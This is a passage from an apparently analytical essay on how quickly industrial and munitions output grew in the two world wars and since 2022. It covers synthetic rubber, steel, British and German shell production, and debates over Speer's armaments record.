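| August 1944 | Petroleum | 55,000 | – |

The three largest petroleum plants opened 23 to 29 months after the government set its 700,000-ton target, and the two that had opened by June 1944 were still producing well below capacity. The alcohol plants exceeded their ratings almost from the start, although new plants usually need time to reach full output. They supplied about three-quarters of all the butadiene made up to June 1944. In 1943 Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* had forecast that alcohol's share would be only 30 per cent by the end of that year.

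Standard's butadiene plant had a lead time of at least 20 months, longer than Rockoff's account suggests. He notes that the plant was running by May 1943, only eight months after the Baruch committee reported. But Standard had been doing engineering work for a plant at Baton Rouge before September 1941, when Jones's agency told it to stop, and had then continued at its own expense.

Once the first plants opened, growth was very fast. PSLC, an educational site on polymers, gives yearly output of Buna S.

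| Year | Output (tons) | Multiple of previous year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 | 2 months |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 | 6 months |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 | 6 years |

The doubling time of two months means very little, because there was almost no production in 1942. Four rubber plants were running by the end of that year, but they had hardly any butadiene. The capacity of the butadiene plants in the first table rose from 80,000 tons in February 1943 to 265,000 in August, doubling every three and a half months, and then to 470,000 a year later, doubling every 14 or 15 months. This growth came from one round of construction, as plants planned mostly in 1942 opened one after another. Rubber plants don't produce the equipment needed to build more rubber plants, so doubling capacity again would have required another round of construction, which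 would have taken another year or two.

Synthetic rubber output in 1944 equalled 86 per cent of the natural rubber used in 1941. The country had built a new basic industry in about three years from the decision of January 1942. The industry cost about $700 million, or some 2.4 per cent of Gordon's estimate for all wartime spending on manufacturing plant. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts the cost at about $750 million and lists 15 Buna S rubber plants, 16 butadiene plants and 5 styrene plants among those the government financed.

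The rubber still came later than the government had planned. Late in 1942, Time's *Science Post Baruch Report* described two big butadiene plants as almost complete and forecast 22 more by the following July. By the end of that July, only four of the eight plants in the table had opened. The Baruch committee had planned on 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943, but the factories delivered less than half of that.

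By 1944 the bottleneck had moved from producing synthetic rubber to making goods from it. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for almost every product, and some heavy tyres could contain no synthetic at all. Mixing the two took up to a third more labour than working with natural rubber alone. A shortage of mixing mills limited the output of finished goods from January to August 1944, followed by a shortage of workers and, early in 1945, a shortage of carbon black, which strengthens tyres. Synthetic rubber that manufacturers could not use piled up, while stocks of natural rubber fell to 93,650 tons.

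Field thinks buying more natural rubber before the war would have been cheaper than making synthetic rubber. He estimates that buying and storing as much natural rubber as the synthetic plants produced during the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with $2.16 billion to build the plants and run them for two years. His estimate assumes that such large purchases would not have raised the price much. Asian growers did have spare capacity, though Jones claimed they would have held back their rubber if he had offered more. A stockpile would also have had to be ready before anyone knew for certain that the supply would stop.

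### Aluminium and magnesium

The United States already had a working aluminium industry, so existing plants could keep producing, and raise their output where they had room, while new ones were built. This avoided a production gap like the one before the first synthetic rubber plants opened. According to Rockoff, monthly output more than quadrupled between January 1941 and its peak in 1943. The peak came in October, so output doubled about every 16 months. Measured from the 1939 average, output rose 6.9-fold and doubled about every 18 months.

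Magnesium output rose 72-fold from its tiny base. If it peaked around the end of 1943, it doubled about every nine months.

Making aluminium and magnesium takes a great deal of electricity. Aluminium smelters pass a strong current through molten salts containing aluminium oxide, which separates the metal from the oxygen. Most wartime magnesium came from a similar process. At roughly 20,000 kilowatt-hours per ton of aluminium, a smelter producing 100,000 tons a year needs about 230 megawatts, day and night. By commonly cited figures, American aluminium output was about 750,000 tons higher in 1943 than in 1939, and the extra output would have taken about 15 billion kilowatt-hours. That equals about 15 per cent of the increase in electricity from American utilities between 1939 and 1944, although some smelters had their own power stations.

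Light metal production could therefore grow quickly only because the power industry was already very large. If the electricity supply had been so small that smelters used most of it, their growth would soon have depended on how fast the country could build dams and generators.

Aluminium output stopped growing because demand fell. Rockoff writes that by late 1943 the Army had more than enough aircraft on the way and was short of pilots, so it cut orders for airframes.

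### Steel and electricity

Steel and electricity were already huge industries in 1939, and both had spare capacity. The table gives rounded, commonly cited figures. Steel is in short tons (2,000 pounds), and the electricity figures cover utilities but not power stations that factories ran for themselves.

| Year | Steel capacity (million tons a year) | Steel output (million tons) | Share of capacity used | Generating capacity (million kW) | Electricity output (billion kWh) | Share of capacity used |
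|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 82 | 53 | 65% | 39 | 128 | 37% |
| 1941 | 85 | 83 | 98% | 42 | 165 | 45% |
| 1944 | 94 | 90 | 96% | 49 | 228 | 53% |
| 1945 | 96 | 80 | 83% | 50 | 222 | 51% |

Steel output rose 70 per cent between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of six and a half years. Capacity rose only 15 per cent and at that rate would have taken about 25 years to double. On a logarithmic scale, higher utilisation of capacity accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in output.

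Nearly all of that gain came before Pearl Harbor. By 1941 the mills were running near full capacity, so further growth required new furnaces. Steel output rose by 8 per cent over the next three years, while munitions output rose sevenfold.

Utilities generated 78 per cent more electricity in 1944 than in 1939, which implies a doubling time of six years. Their generating capacity rose 26 per cent, a doubling time of about 15 years. Higher utilisation accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in output. A power company needs enough generators to meet the highest demand of the day and year, so some are idle at other times. War plants that worked through the night used power when shops and homes needed little, so the same generators could produce more over the year.

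A large industry is hard to multiply because the new plants are large relative to the whole economy. Doubling steel capacity would have meant adding another 82 million tons, and steel mills contain a lot of steel. Building a mill to open in 1945 would have taken metal and equipment from ships and tanks in 1942 and 1943. The rubber programme caused the same problem on a smaller scale, since its plants needed boilers, valves, pumps and stainless steel that other war programmes also needed.

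### How long weapons can outgrow their materials

American munitions output grew 22-fold in four years, although steel and electricity output did not even double. This was possible only because munitions production at first used a small share of the country's steel and electricity, then drew more away from civilian uses as it grew.

Such growth has a time limit, which depends on the starting share, the highest share that the war industries can take, and the two growth rates:

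years until the limit = ln(highest share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(annual multiplier for war goods ÷ annual multiplier for the material)

Suppose weapons take 2 per cent of a country's steel at first and can take at most 60 per cent, because railways, farms and power stations need the rest. Weapons output triples each year, steel output grows 11 per cent a year, and the steel in each weapon stays the same. Weapons production reaches the 60 per cent limit after 3.4 years, when it has grown 43-fold. After that, weapons output can grow only as fast as steel output, doubling every six or seven years instead of every seven or eight months.

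Even if steel output grew faster, at 20 per cent a year, weapons production would reach the limit set by steel less than four months later, though it could then double about every four years. Factories may also ease the limit by using less steel or replacing it with something more plentiful. But anyone who forecasts by extending the early growth of a finished product also has to explain where its materials and power will come from once civilian users have little left to give up.

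Fast growth in small industries such as magnesium and synthetic rubber doesn't remove this limit. Their new plants still need steel and power from the large industries, as do the factories that use their products.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The priority ratings of 1942 ranked orders but didn't limit how much metal officials could promise. Main contractors could also pass their ratings on to subcontractors, and usually chose the highest rating they could justify.

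Suppose the mills can supply 100 tons of steel, and three contractors with the top rating each need 50 tons to complete an order. If the mills divide the steel equally, each contractor gets 33 tons and nobody finishes. If an official instead allots 50 tons to each of two contractors and tells the third to wait, those two can complete their orders.

The Controlled Materials Plan applied this second method to steel, copper and aluminium, which the War Production Board divided among the agencies that placed war orders. An agency could award a contract only if its allotment was large enough to complete the work. Most weapons contained at least one of the three metals, so controlling the metals limited total war production without a separate ration for every component.

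This method is most useful when a country has enough of a material but sends it to the wrong places. The Baruch committee thought this was the usual problem in 1942. It found that only a few materials were too scarce to meet essential needs, while many were missing where and when factories needed them. It blamed non-essential uses, a failure to control inventories and a confused system of priorities.

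The plan came too late to explain much of the growth in war output. Rockoff also mentions some evidence that the Army Air Forces ignored it for a time even after it became compulsory, giving the Board one set of figures and aircraft makers another.

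## Munitions in the First World War, and shells since 2022

The United States in 1940 had idle workers, plentiful materials and more than a year to prepare before it joined the fighting. The countries that went to war in 1914 had fewer of these advantages. Their armies needed artillery shells most. A shell is a hollow steel case, shaped on a lathe and then filled with explosive or metal balls. To fire it, gunners also need a fuse and a charge of propellant. Many engineering workshops could make the case, but far fewer could make the other components.

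### British output, 1914–1918

By 1914 most armies had stored 1,000 to 1,500 shells per gun and expected them to last about six months, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Expectations of Shell Consumption*. France ran short within six weeks, and Britain and Germany by November.

The table combines yearly shell totals from StrategyPage's *British Munitions Production During the Great War, 1914-1918* with figures for other products from Broadberry and Howlett (2014), in *Lessons Learned?*

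| Year | Shells | Doubling time for shells | Aircraft | Machine guns | Steel (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 0.5 million | – | 245 | 300 | 7.8 million |
| 1915 | 6.0 million | 3 months | 1,933 | 6,100 | 8.6 million |
| 1916 | 45.7 million | 4 months | 6,149 | 33,500 | 9.0 million |
| 1917 | 76.2 million | 16 months | 14,748 | 79,700 | 9.7 million |
| 1918 | 67.3 million | – | 32,018 | 120,900 | 9.5 million |

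Shell output rose about 150-fold between 1914 and 1917, doubling every five months. Steel output rose by 24 per cent, a rate at which it would double in nine and a half years. Starting from 1914 exaggerates the growth in shells. Between 1915 and 1917, shell output doubled every six and a half months. The Minister of Munitions told Parliament in August 1916 that early output was so small that "any percentages of increases gave fantastic results", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive.

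Britain had less spare capacity than the United States would have in 1940, and its real GDP grew only 13 per cent between 1913 and 1918. But government spending rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1913 to 39 per cent in 1917. Some of the resources for war production were diverted from making other capital goods. Merchant shipbuilding, for example, fell by two-thirds between 1913 and 1916 as yards switched to warships.

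*A War of Machinery*, by Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, gives quarterly figures for shells delivered to the stores where inspectors examined them. Deliveries rose from 2.3 million in the third quarter of 1915 to 4.4 million, 6.9 million and 8.8 million over the next three quarters. They doubled in a little under five months on average, but they rose by about 2 million each quarter, so growth was closer to linear than exponential. Deliveries hardly rose in the second half of 1916.

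These figures add up to 33.6 million shells for 1916, well below the yearly total in the table. The two counts probably cover different types of shell or different stages of production. In both, growth was fastest in 1915 and early 1916.

### How long the new factories took

The shortage of shells helped bring down the Liberal government in May 1915. The new coalition set up a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, which took control of contracts and machine tools and began to open national factories. By the end of December there were 73 new sites, according to *Ministry of Munitions* in Grace's Guide. The National Shell Factories mostly used existing buildings and at first made light shells. The National Projectile Factories, which specialised in heavy shells, were mostly newly built.

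These factories contributed almost nothing to the growth of 1915. In a 1919 memorandum quoted by the National Archives, Walter Layton, the Ministry's head of statistics, wrote that the Ministry's shell orders produced no results until the beginning of 1916. The projectile factories produced nothing until that summer, about a year after the Ministry began work. Major-General Stanley von Donop, who had run munitions supply at the War Office, wrote that not one round made in October 1915 came from a Ministry order. Von Donop had a reputation to defend, but Layton, who had reason to credit his own department, largely agreed with him.

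The first large increases therefore came from War Office orders to existing arms makers and the engineering firms that joined them. Historic England lists railway and tramway workshops, a toy factory and a herring curing works among the places that turned to war work. The Ministry did help these firms finish their orders. Some contractors, for example, had cases but no detonators, while others had spare parts they could not use, so Glyn West, a Ministry official, moved components to the contractors closest to completing their shells.

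New factories could operate well below capacity after they opened. In July 1916 the projectile factories were making only 20 per cent of the shells they were designed to make. They had 72 per cent of their staff at work, but only 41 per cent of the machine tools delivered to them were in operation. One factory in Glasgow had a contract for 6,000 high-explosive shells a week and was delivering 300.

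Other parts of the supply chain had similar delays. According to Royal Arsenal History's *UK World War I National Filling Factories*, a fuse-filling plant in Coventry was completed in September 1916, a year after the contract, then stopped in December because its fuses were failing. Explosives capacity grew faster. Christopher Addison, a later Minister of Munitions, said it was 28 times as large in March 1917 as in March 1915, which implies a doubling time of five months. But Britain had begun the war without a chemical industry large enough to make explosives in bulk. Steel took longest. Broadberry and Howlett write that steelmakers expanded capacity to 12 million tons a year, but completed much of the new plant only in 1919 and 1920, after the war.

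### Skilled workers and defective shells

Britain could not make more shells without more machine tools, and it was short of the skilled workers who built them. American Machinist surveyed 114 British machine-tool firms in March 1915 and found that they had lost an average of 17 per cent of their workers in the first six months of the war. Army recruiters kept taking mechanics even though the War Office knew that this slowed production.

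Tool builders also hesitated to expand because many expected a short war. In November 1914 the chairman of Greenwood & Batley, a Leeds engineering company, refused to invest more in making shell lathes because he expected a glut after the war. American aircraft manufacturers had the same worry in 1940.

The Ministry's main answer to the labour shortage was dilution, in which managers divided skilled jobs into simpler tasks and gave the repetitive ones to less skilled workers, many of them women. This gave skilled workers more time to set up machines and do other difficult work. Dilution spread slowly among the tool builders, who employed about 500 women in a workforce of 35,000 in October 1915. The number of women passed 3,000 in July 1916, and by November 1918 they made up nearly a quarter of the workforce.

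In 1916 Britain had a severe shortage of machine tools, yet the factories that made them ran far fewer hours than their equipment allowed. Lloyd George complained to the tool builders in January that 90 per cent of their machinery stood idle at night. Employers replied that they lacked skilled men to supervise a night shift, and the number of night workers rose by only 3 per cent between January and July.

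Training was also a problem in the shell factories. At Thomas Firth's projectile factory near Sheffield, semi-skilled workers often broke machines, and there were too few toolmakers to repair them. The company copied a training scheme that had produced 84 tool setters at another factory, but trained only 13. Design changes caused further delay. Two weeks before the Battle of the Somme, which began in July 1916, one contractor was 58 per cent short of its weekly target of 6,000 six-inch shells because a change in the shell's design had forced it to wait for new cutting tools.

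The Ministry increased output partly by relaxing specifications and shortening inspections. About 30 per cent of the shells that British guns fired on the Somme failed to explode. If every shell made in the summer of 1915 had worked, and 30 per cent of those made in the spring of 1916 were duds, output of working shells would have doubled in a little over six months, compared with a little under five for all shells. The real difference is probably smaller, because some earlier shells were defective too.

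Total output figures also don't show that production was skewed towards shells that were easier to make. High-explosive shells, which the army needed to destroy barbed wire and trenches, took 29 machining operations, many of them on special machines. Firms could make shrapnel shells, which scattered metal balls, on ordinary lathes, so many concentrated on those.

### The Hindenburg Programme

Two large production efforts in the First World War fell well short of their goals, and lists of wartime production successes usually leave them out. In Germany, the attempt to expand capacity made existing shortages worse. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff took command of the army in August 1916, after heavy losses at Verdun and on the Somme. They wanted to double the output of shells and trench mortars and triple the output of artillery and machine guns. Weapons and Warfare,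 a military history site, gives their deadline as May 1917.

In *The Hindenburg Program* (1916), Hindenburg argued that the Allies could buy from factories throughout the neutral world, while Germany and its allies had only their own resources. He concluded that Germany must devote everything it could produce to the war, and called for compulsory service for all men between 16 and 60.

German planners had previously matched orders for guns and shells to the supply of propellant and explosives, since extra shell cases were useless without them. The new programme required twice as many shells but raised the monthly propellant target only from 10,000 tons to 12,000. Even if the chemical plants had met this target, they could not have made enough propellant for all the new guns and shells.

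Building the factories also took steel, coal, labour and railway wagons that existing plants needed. EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* describes transport bottlenecks and coal output that fell short of industry's needs. A railway crisis followed early in 1917. In February steel output was about 252,000 tons below expectations and explosives output 1,100 tons below target. The army released 125,000 skilled workers to industry and exempted hundreds of thousands more from conscription, although it was short of men itself.

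Suppose a country has 60,000 tons of steel a month for making shells and uses a quarter of it for a year to build new shell factories. Shell output falls by 25 per cent during that year. If the new factories raise capacity by half, running all the factories, old and new, at full capacity takes 90,000 tons of steel a month. If the supply is still 60,000 tons, output only returns to its original level, and the country never recovers the shells it gave up.

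Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, joined the programme and invested more than 454 million kronen in six months, largely in new factories, according to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*. It planned to double shell production from 2 million to 4 million a month, but it produced fewer shells in 1917 than it had before. Its war ministry thought for a time that it could find the steel by allotting less to railway carriages, tracks and bridges, although transport was already in crisis. The programme did, however, meet its rifle ammunition target within months.

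Historians disagree more about how much the programme added to the shortages than about the shortages themselves. *Hindenburg Program*, a discussion on a First World War forum, summarises the historian Gerald Feldman as blaming it for much of the transport crisis and the lack of coal and steel. The Allied blockade and a bad winter would have caused serious difficulties anyway. The programme was also not a complete failure. By the summer of 1917 the German army in the west had 6,700 field guns, up from 5,300, and 4,300 heavy guns, up from 3,700. These are increases of 26 and 16 per cent in the number of guns in service. Output may have grown more, but the figures still suggest that the programme fell far short of its original ambition.

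### American production, 1917–1918

The United States had ample materials, and its factories had been filling Allied orders since 1914. Even so, much of what it ordered after declaring war in April 1917 arrived too late, because the war ended 19 months later.

Aircraft production fell furthest short. The United States had only 55 training planes when it entered the war, according to USGenNet's *Let's Look at the Record*. In July 1917 Congress voted $640 million for aviation, to pay for a programme of about 22,600 planes. The main combat plane that American factories built was the DH-4, a British design. Roads to the Great War's *American Failure* reports that they delivered 4,846, and that the government cancelled the 7,500 still on order. Deliveries therefore came to about 39 per cent of the DH-4s ordered. The factories also built thousands of trainers, but no American-designed plane fought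 at the front.

Car makers did better with engines, as they would in the Second World War. They built 20,748 Liberty engines, the type used in the DH-4, before the armistice of November 1918.

The US Army bought artillery from France and Britain for its first divisions and sent steel and copper in return. American factories were supposed to equip later divisions, but fewer than 500 of the roughly 3,500 guns that the Army had in France at the armistice were American-made. Some official totals are higher because they include production after the armistice. USGenNet's summary lists more than 3,000 complete artillery units from American plants, as many as the country bought from its allies, but it counts output to the end of April 1919, more than five months after the fighting stopped.

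Shipbuilding followed a similar pattern. In September 1917 the government ordered a huge shipyard with 50 slipways at Hog Island, near Philadelphia. The yard launched its first ship in August 1918 but delivered it in December, a month after the armistice, so none of the 122 ships it eventually built served in the war. Hog Island launched its first ship about 11 months after work on the site began, compared with six months for Marinship in 1942.

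Rifle production went much better. According to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers, American factories made an average of 233,562 rifles a month from July to September 1918, compared with Britain's 112,821. American companies had already built large rifle factories to fill British orders, so they could adapt a British design to American ammunition instead of starting again. By the armistice the United States had also completed about 12 million shells for its 75 mm field guns.

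The main cause of the failures was lack of time. An aircraft assembly plant begun on the day the United States declared war in 1917 would have completed its first acceptable plane only a month before the armistice if it had matched the average pace of new American plants in the Second World War. Factories also had to adapt European designs to American engines, measurements and production methods. The government had placed many orders for a 1919 campaign, so some equipment was late only because the war ended sooner than expected.

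### Shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created another shortage of artillery shells. The standard Western shell is 155 mm in diameter and weighs about 100 pounds. Many British shells of the First World War weighed only 18 pounds, so growth rates are easier to compare than totals. The table gives approximate American output, based on figures US Army officials announced.

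| Date | 155 mm shells a month | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | – |
| Autumn 2023 | 28,000 | 20 months |
| Spring 2024 | 36,000 | 17 months |
| Autumn 2024 | 40,000 | over 3 years |
| Summer 2025 | 40,000 | no growth |

The Army had aimed to produce 100,000 shells a month by the end of 2025, then moved the date to mid-2026. Meeting the later date would have meant an average doubling time of about 18 months since the invasion, nearly four times as long as in Britain in 1915–16.

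European growth is harder to measure because officials usually report capacity rather than output. The European Commission put capacity at about 300,000 shells a year in 2022 and 1 million in January 2024, which implies a doubling time of 13 months. It set a target of 2 million for the end of 2025. But in July 2024 an investigation by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and other news organisations reported an industry estimate that capacity was about 580,000 a year. On that estimate, capacity was doubling only every two and a half years.

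In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, including shells from existing stocks, but it had supplied only about half by the deadline.

Explosives and propellant have been among the worst bottlenecks. The United States stopped making TNT, the usual filling for these shells, in 1986. The Army did not sign a contract for a new plant in Kentucky until November 2024, and planned to complete the plant in 2028. Europe had one large TNT producer, in Poland. Propellant requires nitrocellulose, which manufacturers usually make from short cotton fibres, and Europe bought much of its supply from China.

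Making shell cases requires forging presses and special machine tools. General Dynamics opened a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, in May 2024 to make up to 30,000 cases a month with Turkish equipment, but its production lines took longer than planned to start. In Germany the arms company Rheinmetall began building a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. It planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027. Eighteen months is fairly quick for building a factory, but on this schedule it would reach full output about three years after construction began.

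Construction was delayed partly because many governments were slow to sign multi-year orders, and companies did not want to build factories that might have no customers once the war ended. Germany agreed a framework contract with Rheinmetall worth up to €8.5 billion in June 2024, more than two years after the invasion.

Governments also spent far less than in either world war. In 2023 the European Union set aside €500 million to expand ammunition production, about 0.003 per cent of its yearly economic output. National governments added much more, and the United States spent billions of dollars, but none of them reorganised its economy around the war. Car makers kept making cars, and no Western government ordered railway workshops or toy factories to produce shells. The slow growth since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how fast Western industry could expand at most.

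Some delays would have remained even with more money, because the arms industry had fewer suppliers than during the Cold War. The US Defense Department counted 51 main aerospace and defence contractors in the 1990s and 5 in 2022. Many smaller suppliers had also left the industry, and orders had been too low to keep spare production lines open. Britain also lacked explosives plants and suitable lathes in 1915, but hundreds of its engineering firms could begin machining shell cases while the government built the rest of the supply chain.

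## Germany and the Soviet Union in the Second World War

German and Soviet arms output each doubled about every two years during the Second World War. Over the same years, Germany added heavily to its stock of machines, while Soviet production of machine tools and steel fell by more than half.

### The German armaments index

Historians usually measure German arms output with an index compiled by statisticians in the armaments ministry. One of them, Rolf Wagenführ, published it after the war, and *Anhang*, a German statistical appendix, reprints it. Its base is the average for January and February 1942, set at 100.

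| Year | All armaments | Doubling time | Guns and small arms | Ammunition | Tanks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | – | – | 80 | 112 | – | – |
| 1941 | 98 | – | 106 | 102 | 81 | 97 |
| 1942 | 142 | 22 months | 137 | 166 | 130 | 133 |
| 1943 | 222 | 19 months | 234 | 247 | 330 | 216 |
| 1944 | 277 | 38 months | 348 | 306 | 536 | 277 |

Total German arms output rose 2.8-fold between 1941 and 1944, doubling every 24 months on average, but growth was uneven. Output doubled about every 12 months between February 1942 and May 1943, then hardly changed until February 1944. The Strategist's *Graph(s) of the week* attributes the pause to the British bombing of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Output then rose 39 per cent in five months, to its peak in July 1944.

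The index exaggerates the growth after 1941. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, point out that the ministry deliberately chose two months of low output as its base. The index for guns and small arms had reached 126 in July 1941, but fell to 83 by December and did not return to its July level until the following May. The ammunition index was at 178 in July 1940 and took two years to pass that level again.

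The index also counted weapons made in occupied countries. In occupied Poland, for example, arms production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. It counted repaired aircraft too, though repairing a plane takes far less work than building one.

### The case for Speer

Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. Wagenführ estimated that arms output tripled between then and the summer of 1944, while Germany's arms workforce grew by only 30 per cent. On those figures, output per worker more than doubled in two and a half years. Many historians assumed that the factories had much the same equipment throughout, so they looked to Speer's organisation of production for the explanation.

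Speer's ministry reduced the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, which allowed longer production runs. It dropped polishing and other finishing work that did not make a weapon more effective. Committees of manufacturers spread the methods of the best firms to the others. In May 1942 the government ordered a general switch from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, a firm that spent more earned a larger profit, while a fixed price let it keep some of what it saved. The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the German war economy's "single great success".

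These reforms came too late to explain the first month of the surge. The index jumped from 97 in February 1942 to 129 in March, but even the simplest fighter took six months to go from raw material to finished plane.

### Factories built before 1942

German factories' equipment changed significantly during the war, contrary to an earlier assumption. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, used neglected records to rebuild the statistics on industrial investment and found a boom beginning in 1936 or 1937, which mainly served to broaden the industrial base for war. Between 1937 and 1939, investment in the arms industries grew considerably while German arms purchases stagnated.

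Budraß and his co-authors found more detailed evidence in the yearly audits of seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry, which accounted for about 40 per cent of German arms production. The firms' published accounts understated their capital because the government let them write off new plant quickly and because rented factories did not appear on their balance sheets. The study corrected for both. The table gives average growth per year.

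| Measure | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and equipment | 18.3% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| Production workers | 24.5% | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Value added per worker | 17.3% in 1938 and 1939, 9.2% in 1940 | 6.0% | 3.5% in 1942, 3.7% in 1943 |

Plant and equipment were growing fast enough before 1941 to double in about four years, but at the rate after 1941 doubling would have taken almost nine. A later version of the study, by Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009), also finds that investment began before the war and was especially high early in the war.

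Two of the reforms usually credited to Speer had reached the aircraft industry before the war. The aviation ministry switched to fixed-price contracts in the spring of 1937. In 1938 it made several companies concentrate on one bomber, the Junkers Ju 88. Junkers coordinated the work and shared its methods with the other firms, and Speer's committees may have copied this arrangement.

At three of the companies, the average labour needed to build a Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. Practice by individual workers cannot explain much of this fall, because so many of them were new. In each year from 1939 to 1942, Junkers recruited the equivalent of about 40 per cent of its workforce. Budraß and colleagues think that managers did most of the learning, by introducing assembly lines and interchangeable parts.

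Workers at Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, did not have time to learn in this way. The plant switched from building a complete bomber to building wings for the Ju 88 in 1940, then to a heavy bomber in 1942 and a fighter in 1944. It ranked first of the seven firms in value added per worker in 1940 but sixth by 1942.

The study underrates productivity when it concludes that aircraft output grew after 1941 mainly because the firms had more workers and equipment and used their capacity more fully. If the number of workers grew by 9.7 per cent a year and value added per worker by 3.6 per cent, total value added would have grown by about 14 per cent a year, but the index for aircraft grew by 49 per cent a year between 1941 and 1943.

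Falling prices explain much of the difference. The value-added figures are in current prices, and the cost of a Ju 88 at Junkers fell by a third between 1940–41 and 1942–43, or about 18 per cent a year. If prices fell at the same rate, 14 per cent growth in money terms would mean about 39 per cent growth in real output. Output per worker would then have risen by roughly 27 per cent a year, much faster than the table suggests. Costs also fell steeply before 1941, so productivity growth may still have slowed. The records therefore support the view that steady improvement began before Speer took office, but not that it had nearly stopped by then.

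### From investment to output

German aircraft firms added plant fastest up to 1940 and kept adding it rapidly in 1941. German aircraft output grew fastest in 1943, by 62 per cent, after rising 37 per cent in 1942. That implies a delay of two to three years between the fastest growth in plant and in output. The Ju 88 took slightly longer. The aviation ministry chose it in May 1938 and production started in 1939, but the factories were not running smoothly until around the end of 1941.

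American aircraft assembly plants took a similar time to reach full production, 31 months on average. But the German estimate is rough, since it compares yearly averages for seven firms with an index for the whole industry. A shortage of workers also probably lengthened the delay in Germany. The army kept drafting men, so companies often lacked the staff for a second or third shift. Junkers lengthened the working week instead, from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41.

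Firms increasingly relied on foreign workers, many of whom the German authorities had deported and forced to work. Heinkel also exploited prisoners from a nearby concentration camp to run additional shifts. Prisoners made up 11 per cent of its production workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944. Heinkel therefore produced more from plant it could not fully use in 1941, without new investment, and its capital was slightly smaller in 1944 than in 1941.

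### The surge of 1944

In February 1944 American bombers attacked Germany's main aircraft factories for six days in a row. The aviation ministry then agreed to share control of aircraft production with Speer's ministry through a new body, the Fighter Staff. Monthly output, measured by airframe weight, doubled between February and July. The number of planes built each month rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 in September, most of them fighters. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), attributes two-thirds of that year's rise in the armaments index to aircraft.

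Karl Otto Saur, Speer's deputy, later told Allied interrogators that the Fighter Staff had revolutionised aircraft production. Tooze doubts this because a fighter took six months to make, so measures that began in February could not have had their full effect before August, after the index had peaked. Much of the growth must therefore have come from earlier decisions by the aviation ministry, which had obtained 560,000 more workers during 1943 and begun to expand engine production.

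The aviation ministry had also drafted a plan in the autumn of 1943 to make 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944. Saur called its targets unachievable, then adopted an almost identical programme once his own ministry was in charge. Much of this account comes from a report by the aviation ministry, which wanted the credit, but Speer partly confirmed it in June 1944, when he told journalists that aircraft production had recovered quickly because his ministry had brought in capacity from the tank industry.

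The Fighter Staff also drove workers much harder. A 72-hour week became normal in aircraft factories. German workers and favoured foreigners received extra food and clothing, while others faced brutal punishment. By the summer, SS subcontractors using camp prisoners made an estimated 35 per cent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg, one of the two camps involved, and its satellite camps.

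### What Speer can take credit for

The aircraft records are an imperfect test of Speer's reforms because his ministry did not control aircraft production until March 1944. It controlled tank and ammunition production much earlier, and between 1941 and 1944 tank output grew 6.6-fold and ammunition output threefold. Budraß and his co-authors accept that they would need to study other industries before extending their conclusion to all German arms production.

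Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, use revised figures for the armaments industry and find no break in 1942. Output expanded continuously, with 1941 the only unusual year. This fits the monthly index for guns and small arms, which fell by a third in the second half of 1941 and so made the recovery look like a new trend. Tooze also thinks the later increases owed much to preparations made before Speer took office, according to the summary of his argument in Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*.

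The best remaining case for Speer is that he moved resources to the most urgent programmes. His ministry admitted in its diary that tank production had held up under bombing in 1943 because he could supply extra steel from "secret sources". Moving steel and factories to tanks, and later from tanks to aircraft, could raise the output of urgently needed weapons in months without a similar increase in total capacity.

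### More machines than Germany could use

In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) compared official German counts of machine tools with American trade surveys. German metalworking firms had at least 702,000 machine tools in 1930, 990,000 in 1938 and 1,565,000 by the end of the war. For the types they could follow throughout, the number rose 57 per cent between 1938 and 1944, a doubling time of about nine years. The metalworking industries' output roughly doubled between 1939 and 1944.

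The American surveys give a more direct estimate of growth in the US stock of machine tools than the wartime production totals do. The stock in American metalworking grew from 896,000 at the start of 1940 to 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, which implies a doubling time of six and a half years.

Germany's stock of machine tools grew by 57 per cent when measured by the number of machines, and by 53 per cent when each type is valued at its 1942 German price. The second measure accounts for differences between types that a simple count ignores. A German bench lathe cost 1,500 Reichsmarks, while the most advanced automatic lathes averaged 27,900.

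Ristuccia and Tooze use a calculation like Field's to separate the contributions of machines, labour and productivity to the growth in German metalworking output between 1939 and 1944. Additional machines accounted for about 17 per cent of the growth and additional workers for 24 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from higher productivity, which here also includes longer hours and better use of existing machines. This method probably understates the importance of investment, because a lack of just a few machines can hold up a whole factory.

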